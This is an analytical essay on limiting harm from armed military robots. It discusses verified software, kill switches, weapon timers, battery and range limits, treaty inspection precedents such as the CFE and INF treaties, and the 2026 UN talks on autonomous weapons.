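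The hackers then tried again with six weeks and the quadcopter's source code, but found no way to take it over. In the 2015 helicopter test, they started with control of the compartment that ran its camera, as if an earlier attack had partly succeeded. After another six weeks, they could crash the camera's software but could not break out of its compartment or disturb the flight.

The team failed in six weeks despite having far more access than an enemy normally would, which is strong evidence that the software can resist remote intrusion. Another team might still succeed, but the proofs give a reason to expect others to fail as well. The result does not cover jamming or false navigation signals, which can mislead an aircraft without breaking into its software.

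For a long time, the main objection to formal verification was the amount of work it required. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, including the development of new tools, and covered about 8,700 lines of code, or roughly two lines per person per working day. At that rate, verifying a robot's million lines of code would take about 2,300 person-years.

AI is beginning to lower this cost, because language models can now write some of these proofs. A separate, much simpler program checks every step of a proof, so nobody has to trust the AI's reasoning. People still have to make sure that the AI has proved the right statement.

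The effort of verification also depends on how much has to be proved. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does everything its specification describes. A proof that a program never writes outside its own memory is much narrower, because the program could still do the wrong thing. But narrow proofs rule out errors that intruders often exploit. If AI makes these proofs easy enough to produce, an army could verify far more of a robot's software and repeat the proofs after each update.

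Lin and colleagues argue that a robot's program is too long for anyone to certify as free of errors. Their argument would be weaker if proving software correct took less work, but such proofs would not help engineers anticipate everything that happens on a battlefield.

### What proofs leave out

**Learned perception.** Robots recognise people and objects with neural networks, which engineers train on examples instead of programming with explicit rules. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved safety properties of collision-avoidance networks with 300 artificial neurons each. The inputs were a few quantities, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, so they could state precisely what the networks should do. Nobody can define a child in terms of pixel values, so engineers cannot write an equally precise requirement for recognising one in a camera image. They can sometimes prove that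 small changes to an image will not alter a network's answer, but the original answer may be wrong.

False satellite signals can lead a robot into a town even if its geofence program has been verified and works correctly. Checking the satellite position against wheel rotations, cameras or motion sensors makes the robot harder to mislead, and the robot should stop if they disagree by a large amount.

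A proof that a system meets its specification does not protect against errors in the specification. On 5 December 2001, an American air controller in Afghanistan changed the battery in a satellite navigation receiver while calling in an air strike. The receiver was designed to display its own position when it restarted. The controller sent those coordinates to a bomber, and the bomb killed three American soldiers and several of their Afghan allies. The receiver and the bomb both worked as designed, so proving that they met their specifications would not have prevented the deaths.

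The seL4 proof assumes that the processor and memory behave as their manuals describe, but heat, radiation or a manufacturing defect can change a stored value. In 2014 researchers showed that a program could, by repeatedly reading parts of a memory chip, alter data in neighbouring parts that it had no permission to change. A timer on a separate circuit helps because it does not use the faulty processor.

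### The kill switch dilemma

A kill switch is meant to stop a robot that misbehaves, and Directive 3000.09 incorporates the principle that people should be able to disengage or deactivate such systems. But Lin and colleagues pointed out that an enemy might learn to use the switch. If one command could stop all of an army's robots, an enemy who stole the code could disable them all. Without a switch, though, the army might be unable to stop a robot that was attacking its own soldiers.

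Encryption solves part of the problem. The robot can require each command to carry a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and reject old commands that an enemy has recorded and resent. If every robot has a different key, someone who steals one key can stop only that robot. Lin and colleagues also worried about a rogue officer taking control of robots, as people have worried about nuclear weapons. Requiring two people to send the command would help, but would slow the response in an emergency.

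Encryption does not prevent jamming. If a robot runs until it receives an order to stop, an enemy who jams its radio can keep the owner from stopping it. A robot that runs only while it receives permission is safer, but the enemy can end its mission by jamming. This second design can suit a robot guarding a depot at home with soldiers nearby, but a robot protecting troops under attack may need to tolerate some loss of contact.

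The dilemma is less severe if the switch does not stop everything at once. A kill switch that cuts an aircraft's engine will make it crash, possibly killing someone. A better switch first disables the weapon and leaves the robot able to land or drive home. An enemy who triggers it gains less, and the owner will hesitate less before using it.

### Timers, separate circuits and rule-enforcing chips

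A timer can disable a robot's weapon unless an operator keeps renewing permission to use it. The timer's length determines how long the robot stays dangerous after it loses contact, but a very short timer will often disarm a robot that is working properly.

Suppose the control station sends a renewal every ten seconds, and interference blocks one in ten at random. If the weapon disarms after three missed renewals in a row, it will disarm by accident about eight times a day. If the limit is six, it will do so about once every four months. The extra 30 seconds reduces safety only slightly, since a robot moving at 2 m/s covers 60 m in that time. Real interference is less random, because a hill can block every renewal for several minutes, so the owner should measure the gaps along the actual route.

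The operator also has to know whether the robot is behaving normally. If an intruder sends false images and position data to the control station, the operator may keep renewing permission for a hijacked robot. Renewal should therefore depend on independent information, such as video from a fixed camera that can see the robot. A weapon battery that expires after a fixed time is a useful backup, because a deceived operator cannot renew it by radio.

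A designer can give the circuit that fires a robot's weapon its own radio, processor and key, so that an intruder who takes over the driving computer still cannot fire. The driving computer has to process maps, camera images and radio messages, which gives an intruder many possible ways in, while the firing circuit needs very few inputs. HACMS achieved a similar separation between programs sharing one computer. Separate circuits add weight and cost, but they also protect against faults in the processor that such programs share.

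The separation has to include the operator's view of the target. If the picture passes through the driving computer, an intruder could substitute a false one and trick the operator into shooting the wrong person. Even complete separation does not stop an intruder from driving the robot into someone.

This arrangement suits a weapon that a person fires. If the robot chooses its own targets, the driving computer or something equally complex must be able to request a shot. The separate circuit can then check only simple conditions, such as the time, the direction of the gun and the number of rounds already fired.

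**Rule-enforcing chips.** A more ambitious idea is a chip that would check a robot's actions against a set of rules and resist attempts to alter those rules. The closest detailed proposal concerns chips for training and running AI models. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a small "guarantee processor" attached to each AI chip. It would enforce agreed rules and report on how the owner had used the chip. A secure enclosure would protect it, and the device would disable itself if it detected tampering.

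A similar chip in a robot could block any shot outside an approved area or period, even if an intruder controlled the main computer. But it would rely on the same position signals and cameras as that computer, so it could not detect every false signal or image. It is better described as well-protected software than as a hardware limit, because whoever held the right keys could update its rules.

Aarne and Petrie note that a chip's physical defences are much harder to verify than its software and logical design, and that designing such defences is a less established science than cryptography. Commercial security chips may also be too weak, since their designers usually plan for less determined attackers.

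Countries that distrust each other could each supply one of two guarantee processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. In a robot this would bring back the kill switch dilemma, because either supplier could stop the robot by making its own processor disagree. Aarne and Petrie see a similar danger if one bloc designs the processors for another. The designing bloc could restrict the other's chips through a deliberate flaw in the mechanism that licenses them to operate.

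They also suggest taking apart a random sample of finished chips to look for sabotage. If inspectors test one chip in 1,000, they have a 63% chance of catching a batch that includes 1,000 compromised chips. With only ten compromised chips, the chance falls to 1%. An attacker may need many chips to train a powerful AI model in secret, but ten hijacked robots could do serious harm, so an army would have to test a much larger share of its chips.

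| Safeguard | Can a remote intruder fire the weapon? | Effect of jamming | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timer that needs renewal | Only until permission lapses | Disarms the robot | A deceived operator may keep renewing |
| Separate weapons circuit | No, if it has no data connection to the driving computer | Prevents the operator from firing | The intruder can still drive the robot |
| Rule-enforcing chip | Only within the rules | None, unless the rules need renewal | False sensor signals and stolen update keys |

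An ordinary engineering team could implement the first two. A rule-enforcing chip would take much longer to develop and makes most sense for robots that have to fire without an operator.

### Matching failures to safeguards

The next table adds four types of failure to the five in the incident record. The middle column lists the safeguard that limits the harm if the software fails, and the last column shows how software can make the failure less likely or less serious.

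| Failure | Safeguard that bounds the harm | What software can add |
|---|---|---|
| Lost link | Battery too small to reach people; weapon timer | A tested routine for stopping or returning |
| Wrong action at the launch site | End-stops; keeping people out of the line of fire | Computer-controlled firing arcs |
| Capture | Expiring weapon battery; little ammunition | Erasing encryption keys |
| Remote takeover of one robot | Small battery; separate weapons circuit | Verified compartments |
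| Takeover of many robots | The same limits on each robot; charging that needs a person | Verified compartments; a different key for each robot |
| False navigation signals | Small battery | Comparison with other sensors |
| Mistaken target | A person who approves each shot; little ammunition | Recognition software that can block a shot |
| Wrong orders or specification | Small battery; little ammunition | A check of coordinates against maps of protected places |
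| Enemy use of the kill switch | A switch that disables only the weapon | Encrypted commands; a different key for each robot |

The safeguard against attacking the wrong target is a person, who can also make mistakes. Limiting ammunition reduces the number of possible victims but does not protect the first one.

### A worked specification for a patrol robot

Suppose an army wants an armed robot to patrol an ammunition depot in its own country. The patrol road is 4.5 km long and passes three guarded gates, 1.5 km apart. The nearest houses are 3 km from the road. Lin and colleagues thought armed sentry robots could be acceptable in places like this if everyone knows that trespassers will count as enemies and barriers keep children from wandering in. They compared the risk to that of guard dogs.

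The army chooses the weapon first. A machine-gun bullet can travel about 3.7 km, so the robot could hit the houses from the road without moving, and no battery limit would protect them. The army therefore chooses a grenade launcher with a maximum range of 400 m, so the robot must never get more than 2.6 km from the road.

The robot uses 30 watt-hours (Wh) per kilometre on patrol, when it drives over rough ground with its cameras on. It needs 45 Wh to drive from one gate to the next, so with a reserve of 5 Wh its battery holds 50 Wh. A hijacker would turn off the cameras and take the smoothest route to save energy. In tests on the easiest route towards the houses, without ammunition, the robot never used less than 20 Wh per kilometre. A full battery would therefore take it at most 2.5 km, and its grenades could land 2.9 km from the road, 100 m short of the houses.

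| Function | Requirement | Kind of safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | One 50 Wh battery, in a compartment with no room for another; guards change it by hand at each gate | Hardware |
| Speed | Gears that limit the robot to 2 m/s | Hardware |
| Weapon | Range of 400 m; four rounds | Hardware |
| Firing | Separate circuit with its own radio, camera and key; an operator fires each shot | Hardware, with a small verified program |
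| Lost contact | The weapon is disabled after six missed renewals, or one minute | Hardware timer |
| Expiry | A single-use weapon battery that is dead within two hours of launch | Hardware |
| Route | A geofence along the road, checked against wheel rotations and cameras | Software |
| Targets | Recognition software that can block a shot but cannot request one | Software |
| Intrusion | A verified kernel that separates driving, cameras and radio | Software |
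| Updates | Installation by cable at the depot, after new tests and proofs | Procedure |

Directive 3000.09 would class the robot as semi-autonomous because the operator selects every target, so the robot would not need the senior review that many autonomous weapons do. The recognition software is connected to the weapons circuit by a single wire that can only prevent firing. If the software mistakes a soldier for a child, the robot doesn't shoot and the guards have to deal with the intruder. If it mistakes a child for a soldier, the operator still has to decide whether to fire.

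The worst remote attack would begin just after a guard fitted a full battery. The hijacker could drive the robot for about 21 minutes at top speed and might run into people, but could not fire the launcher without also breaking into the separate circuit. The guards would need to clear or search at most about 20 square kilometres around the gate. They should also wait two hours from launch before approaching the robot, because its weapon could still work after the wheels stopped.

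An enemy could disarm the robot by jamming the radio for a minute. The army can accept this because there are guards at all three gates and the loss of contact would be a warning. Someone who captured the robot would get a launcher, four grenades and a weapon battery that would soon be dead, although a skilled captor could eventually rebuild the firing circuit.

At one lap every two hours, the specification requires workers to change the main battery 36 times and install 12 new weapon batteries each day. An automatic charger would save most of that work, but a hijacker could use it too.

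The army also has to repeat the calculation when the surroundings change. If someone built houses 2 km from the road, the robot could go no further than 1.6 km from the road, which would limit its battery to 32 Wh. That is too little energy to drive from one gate to the next, so the army would need five battery posts instead of three, or a robot without a launcher.

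## Verifying the limits and keeping states to them

A treaty limit on military robots reassures other states only if their inspectors can check it. Physical limits appeal to arms controllers because an inspector can weigh and measure a robot. It is much harder to tell whether the robot can choose its own targets, since a software update can make a remotely controlled robot autonomous.

In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Lamberth and Scharre proposed that states regulate traits that are easy to observe and hard to change, such as size, weight, power, endurance and payload. States worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people could then ban all small armed drones, regardless of their software. Miles Brundage and colleagues had mentioned range, payload and endurance for the same purpose in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020).

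### What inspectors can measure

Altmann imagined inspectors carrying scales and, for the smallest robots, magnifying equipment. He warned that payload, range and endurance are less clearly defined than mass and harder to verify. For example, a drone's range varies with its speed, load and the wind, while its empty mass is fixed.

| Quantity | How an inspector can check it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
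| Length | Tape measure | Folding wings and rotors |
| Empty mass | Scales | Agreeing which parts are removable |
| Battery energy | Discharge a full battery and record the energy | The owner can fit another battery later |
| Payload | Load the robot until it can no longer move or take off | It may carry more on a shorter trip |
| Endurance | Run the robot until it stops | The result varies with speed, load and temperature |
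| Range | Calculate it from energy, power and speed | The owner may not show the most efficient speed |

A simple way for inspectors to measure how much energy a battery holds is to discharge it at a steady power and time how long it lasts. If the limit is 50 Wh, a battery discharged at 100 W should be empty within half an hour, and one that lasts an hour holds twice the permitted energy. Weighing the battery is not enough, because a newer type may hold more energy at the same weight.

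Inspectors can test a random sample of robots instead of every one. If a state owns 10,000 and has put oversized batteries in 100 of them, inspectors who test 300 at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. With ten test benches, 300 half-hour tests would take 15 hours. The 95% figure applies only if the state declares all its robots and cannot choose which ones the inspectors see.

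Measurements can also reveal military secrets. Lamberth and Scharre cite work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on how the openness that proves a state's compliance may also show a rival where that state is vulnerable. A robot's weight reveals little, but an enemy who knows its exact endurance knows how long to hide from it. Inspectors could reduce this problem by recording only whether a robot passes, not by how much.

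### Inspecting the software instead

To verify a direct limit on autonomy, inspectors have to examine a weapon's software, which the owner can replace after they leave. Lamberth and Scharre consider two remedies. The first is a device on each weapon that alerts inspectors to any change in its software. It would need further technical work, and it could cause a false alarm if an army installed a routine upgrade just before a conflict and its rivals mistook the alert for a breach. The second is to build the permitted program into read-only memory or a purpose-built chip, an idea related to proposals for chips that enforce rules on AI.

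*AI Verification* (2021), written by Matthew Mittelsteadt for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, covers on-site inspections and continuous checks between them. Continuous checks matter far more for software than for hardware, because a state can send new code to its whole fleet overnight but needs parts and labour to fit new batteries.

An inspector can estimate how far a robot can go by testing its battery, but the test does not show how the robot picks targets. A treaty meant to keep people in charge of each attack therefore still needs software inspection, or a ban that also covers remotely controlled robots.

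### How earlier limits held up

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) defined a battle tank partly by an unladen weight of at least 16.5 tonnes and a gun of at least 75 mm calibre. Inspectors could check both figures, and states destroyed or converted tens of thousands of weapons under the treaty.

The worst early disputes over the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe were about where weapons were and which service owned them. Before the signing in 1990, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of tanks, armoured vehicles and guns east of the Urals, outside the area the treaty covered. It also transferred three army divisions to coastal defence and argued that the limits did not apply to their equipment, but gave way in 1991. Better definitions of a tank would not have prevented these disputes or Russia's withdrawal in 2023, to which NATO's members responded by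 suspending the treaty.

The definitions fit robots badly. A lighter armoured vehicle counted if it was built to carry infantry, or if it weighed at least 6 tonnes and had a 75 mm gun. The Uran-9, a Russian ground robot of about 10 tonnes, has a 30 mm cannon and carries nobody, so it seems to fall outside every class. A vehicle without a crew can also do without much of the armour that would protect one, which makes it easier to fit a powerful gun and stay under a weight threshold.

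In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty to give up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which flew further. Their first stages looked alike from outside, and the same factory at Votkinsk assembled both missiles. The Americans worried that the Soviet Union might build or hide SS-20s under cover of SS-25 production.

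The treaty dealt with this by letting American inspectors live beside the factory and watch its gate for up to 13 years. They could measure large loads leaving the factory, X-ray missile canisters and open a few each year. At former SS-20 bases, inspectors used neutron detectors, because the SS-20's three warheads gave off a different pattern of radiation from the SS-25's single warhead.

The arrangement worked, but it took a permanent team to watch one factory making a small number of very large objects. Ukraine buys small drones by the million, and many of its suppliers are workshops that could move to another building within days. Gate inspections might suit large combat aircraft or robot tanks, but they would not suit quadcopters.

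The INF Treaty later collapsed over a missile whose range the two sides disputed. In January 2019 Russia displayed the canister of its 9M729 cruise missile and gave the range as 480 km, just under the treaty's 500 km limit. The United States said that Russia had flown the missile well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher, and then over shorter distances from a mobile one. The canister could not settle the dispute because it did not show how much fuel was inside or how efficiently the engine burned it. The United States left the treaty that August.

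The Missile Technology Control Regime, which limits exports, avoids some of this confusion by defining range carefully. A drone's range is the greatest one-way distance it could fly with full tanks, at its most efficient speed and height, in still air, ignoring any limits on its radio link. Under this definition, the US Army's Shadow would have had a range of hundreds of miles. Under the regime's rules, exporters should also consider whether a buyer could trade payload for range.

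A treaty on robots could copy this definition almost word for word, because it essentially describes a robot's reach. The regime has no inspectors, but Lamberth and Scharre count it among the informal agreements that have had some success.

### How a limit erodes

A state can comply on the day of an inspection while preparing to break the limit later. Japan had used up its allowance of cruisers with 8-inch (203 mm) guns under the London Naval Treaty of 1930, so it built the Mogami class with 6.1-inch (155 mm) guns. It designed the ships to take the larger guns later, and fitted them after the naval treaties lapsed.

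Batteries are much easier to replace than naval guns. If a technician needs 15 minutes for each robot, 50 technicians could refit 10,000 robots in 50 hours, provided the larger batteries were already in stock. A compartment with no spare room keeps out larger batteries, but not better ones of the same size. Inspectors could seal the compartments and count the batteries in depots, but they would struggle to count civilian batteries that fit the robots.

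Designers also build machines that fall just under a threshold. The BrahMos, a cruise missile that Russia and India developed together, at first had an official range of 290 km. Russia belonged to the export regime and India did not, and the regime controls missiles that can fly 300 km, even with a light payload. India joined in 2016, and the following year it tested a version with a range of about 450 km. The threshold held the range down while it applied, but a machine designed to stay just under a limit may be able to exceed it soon after the limit is lifted.

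Definitions leave gaps too. Lamberth and Scharre point out that the rules before the First World War banned poison gas only when projectiles released it. Germany released the chlorine at Ypres from canisters, so the attack was technically allowed. Similarly, a treaty that capped the energy of batteries would not cover petrol engines, and one that capped the explosive each robot carried would not stop two robots from attacking together.

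Unarmed robots are a harder problem because arming them can be quick and cheap, as it was for the Mavic camera drones in Ukraine. The CFE Treaty had to deal with training aircraft that could carry weapons. It let states reclassify a limited number as unarmed after removing the equipment needed to use weapons, and other states could inspect the result. This works for an aircraft with built-in wiring and weapon mounts, but it gives little assurance about a quadcopter that can carry a grenade on a 3D-printed bracket.

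Civilian parts make the count unreliable in the same way. The cells in a small military drone may be the same type used in power tools and electric bicycles, so a large stock of them does not prove a violation. Inspectors would do better to look for parts with few civilian uses, such as fuzes, warheads and launchers for dozens of drones.

Armed groups and criminals are not parties to treaties and do not admit inspectors. A minimum size rule might hinder them if it stopped companies from selling very small armed drones, but it would not stop people from building them out of hobby parts. Lamberth and Scharre argue that the more widely a weapon spreads, the more states have to agree before a limit works. For small drones, nearly all states may have to agree.

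Governments can reinterpret a limit without openly breaking it. In 2020 the United States wanted the export regime to relax its treatment of large drones, but the members could not agree. The US government then announced that it would treat drones slower than 800 km/h as part of the less restricted class. This covered the Reaper, although its size, range and payload had not changed.

### What states gain and lose

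Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control most often succeeds with weapons that are not especially valuable. They point out that most states have given up chemical weapons, while nuclear states keep their far more terrible weapons because these are so useful politically. By this standard, limits on robots start at a disadvantage, because armies value endurance, range and small size.

If only one side complies with a limit, that side is at a disadvantage. A state that halved the endurance of the Predators in the earlier example while its rival cheated would have to fly nearly four times as often to keep the same target under constant watch.

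States refrain from cheating mainly because they fear retaliation. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. Treaties often helped the two sides coordinate, but a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other, and Morrow concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare". But a rival can only retaliate for violations it notices, and it may not notice an oversized battery until the robot has flown further than the limit allows.

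A limit that states can break by accident is also fragile. In August 1940 German bombers missed their targets and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint that both sides had shown towards cities collapsed. A tailwind can likewise carry a drone well past its usual range, which could look like a violation if a treaty limited how far robots may fly. The treaty should instead limit the energy they carry.

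However, a state that limits its robots' size and energy supply also protects itself, because neither an enemy nor a fault can turn those robots against it for long. It keeps this benefit even if its rivals reject the limits or cheat on them, which is unusual in arms control.

The strength of the reply depends on where the robot operates. Self-interest can lead a state to limit its domestic guard robots and training flights, but it will seldom lead the state to limit its long-range drones over enemy territory, which a rival most wants limited.

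Lamberth and Scharre note that weapons can be easier to ban before armed forces rely on them. It is too late for that with small attack drones. Armies have bought hardly any large autonomous ground robots, however, so they would give up less by accepting an energy limit on them, which may make such a limit easier to agree on.

### Whether a built-in limit would reassure a rival

A state might also limit its own weapons to convince a rival that it does not plan to attack. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study a related problem on a much larger scale. They ask how the United States could make a believable promise not to use overwhelming power from advanced AI to threaten other countries' survival. They worry that those countries might otherwise attack the United States to stop it from gaining such power.

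They distinguish costly signals from foreclosure guarantees. A costly signal is an action whose drawbacks for a state give evidence of its intentions or change its incentives, such as a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. A foreclosure guarantee makes the feared action very difficult or impossible. A hardware limit on a robot is a foreclosure guarantee, since a drone without enough fuel to reach the rival's capital cannot attack it, whatever its owner decides.

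Patell and Guest describe two reasons why a rival may still not be reassured. A state may grow so powerful that breaking its promise becomes worth almost any penalty, and its leaders or their aims may change. Costly signals suffer from both problems. A physical limit does better, because new leaders inherit the same small fuel tanks, but only until they could fit bigger ones.

The rival will therefore want to know how long the change would take and whether it would notice the work under way. In the earlier example, refitting 10,000 robots took 50 hours, which is too little time for a country that needs two weeks to mobilise. If the robots needed new airframes, the work would take months and inspectors would have a good chance of noticing. The rival would also have to believe that the state had declared all its robots and had no tanker drones to refuel them.

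Complete confidence may not be necessary. Patell and Guest think restraint becomes more feasible when rivals are unsure what the United States can or wants to do, because making them somewhat less afraid may then be enough. The measures also need to last only until the strategic situation changes. For robots, this favours modest promises that inspectors can check, such as keeping long-range drones away from a border and storing their fuel elsewhere.

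### The UN talks up to November 2026

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which also includes Amended Protocol II on mines. In 2023 its members asked a Group of Governmental Experts to work out the elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. The group met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 and worked from a draft that its Dutch chair kept revising.

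The draft of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contains limits on time and place but none on size, mass, batteries or fuel. Among the measures it recommends are:

- limiting the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make autonomously
- making sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself
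- keeping the weapon within a defined perimeter

The draft gives no figures and introduces these measures with "should". A state could comply with the second measure by fitting only a radio-operated off switch, which an enemy could jam. Amended Protocol II is much stricter about scattered anti-personnel mines, for which it sets deadlines and maximum failure rates.

The limits on duration and area also don't specify a method of enforcement, so a commander could use an order, a geofence or a small battery. Inspectors can test the battery, but not an order that hasn't been given yet. If negotiators wanted a limit that others could verify, they would have to add a maximum amount of energy or a maximum endurance.

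The draft covers only weapons that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention. It would not have applied to the Hellcat, the Fire Scout or the Shadow, because none of them chose targets. An army could make every weapon the draft covers impossible to hijack and still lose control of a remotely operated one.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after further changes. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The December draft therefore shows the limits that states discussed, not the ones they finally accepted. Human Rights Watch also regretted, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots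 ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), that the report did not reflect all the progress made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

Russia disagreed at the same meeting, saying it saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions and that each state should decide for itself how to keep autonomous weapons under human control. Inspectors would have nothing to measure under that approach.

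The review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations. Activists accused Russia and the United States, among others, of blocking stronger language. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement but conceded that others might view it less favourably.

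### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, was among those disappointed that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding treaty (ICRC, 2026).

The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable or that target people. For all others, it proposes limits on the types of targets and on the area, duration, situations and scale of use. Its position paper (ICRC, 2026) compares these rules with the 1868 ban on exploding bullets and the later ban on blinding lasers, which states agreed before the weapons had caused widespread suffering.

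In August 2026 the ICRC asked the expert group to restore a rule that had appeared in earlier drafts. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains that the rule would let autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus that carries soldiers for a day may be a lawful target, but it could be full of civilians again by the time the weapon strikes.

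Duration also matters in this example because the longer a weapon searches on its own, the more likely it is that the situation has changed since its commander launched it. A small battery would shorten the search, so a hardware limit could serve the ICRC's purpose even though the ICRC does not ask for one. A battery limit cannot enforce the target rule, which depends on recognition software.

The table compares the limits in this draft and the ICRC's proposals with those in other documents.

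| Document | Limit on time | Limit on area | Limit on size or energy | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GGE on LAWS draft, December 2025 | Yes, without a figure | Yes, without a figure | None | Later revised |
| ICRC proposals | Yes, without a figure | Yes, without a figure | None | Proposal |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Must match the commander's intentions | Must match the commander's intentions | None | In force; update ordered |
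| Berlin Statement, 2010 | Endurance, without a figure | Range, without a figure | Payload and minimum size, without figures | Campaigners' proposal |
| Amended Protocol II | 30 and 120 days for scattered anti-personnel mines | Marked and guarded areas for some mines | No maximum size; back-up by exhaustion of a part such as a battery | In force |

The CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block hardware limits there. Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as states did for the Mine Ban Treaty and the Convention on Cluster Munitions. They would probably get stricter rules, but the United States and Russia joined neither of those treaties, and an agreement without them would leave many of the most capable military robots uninspected.
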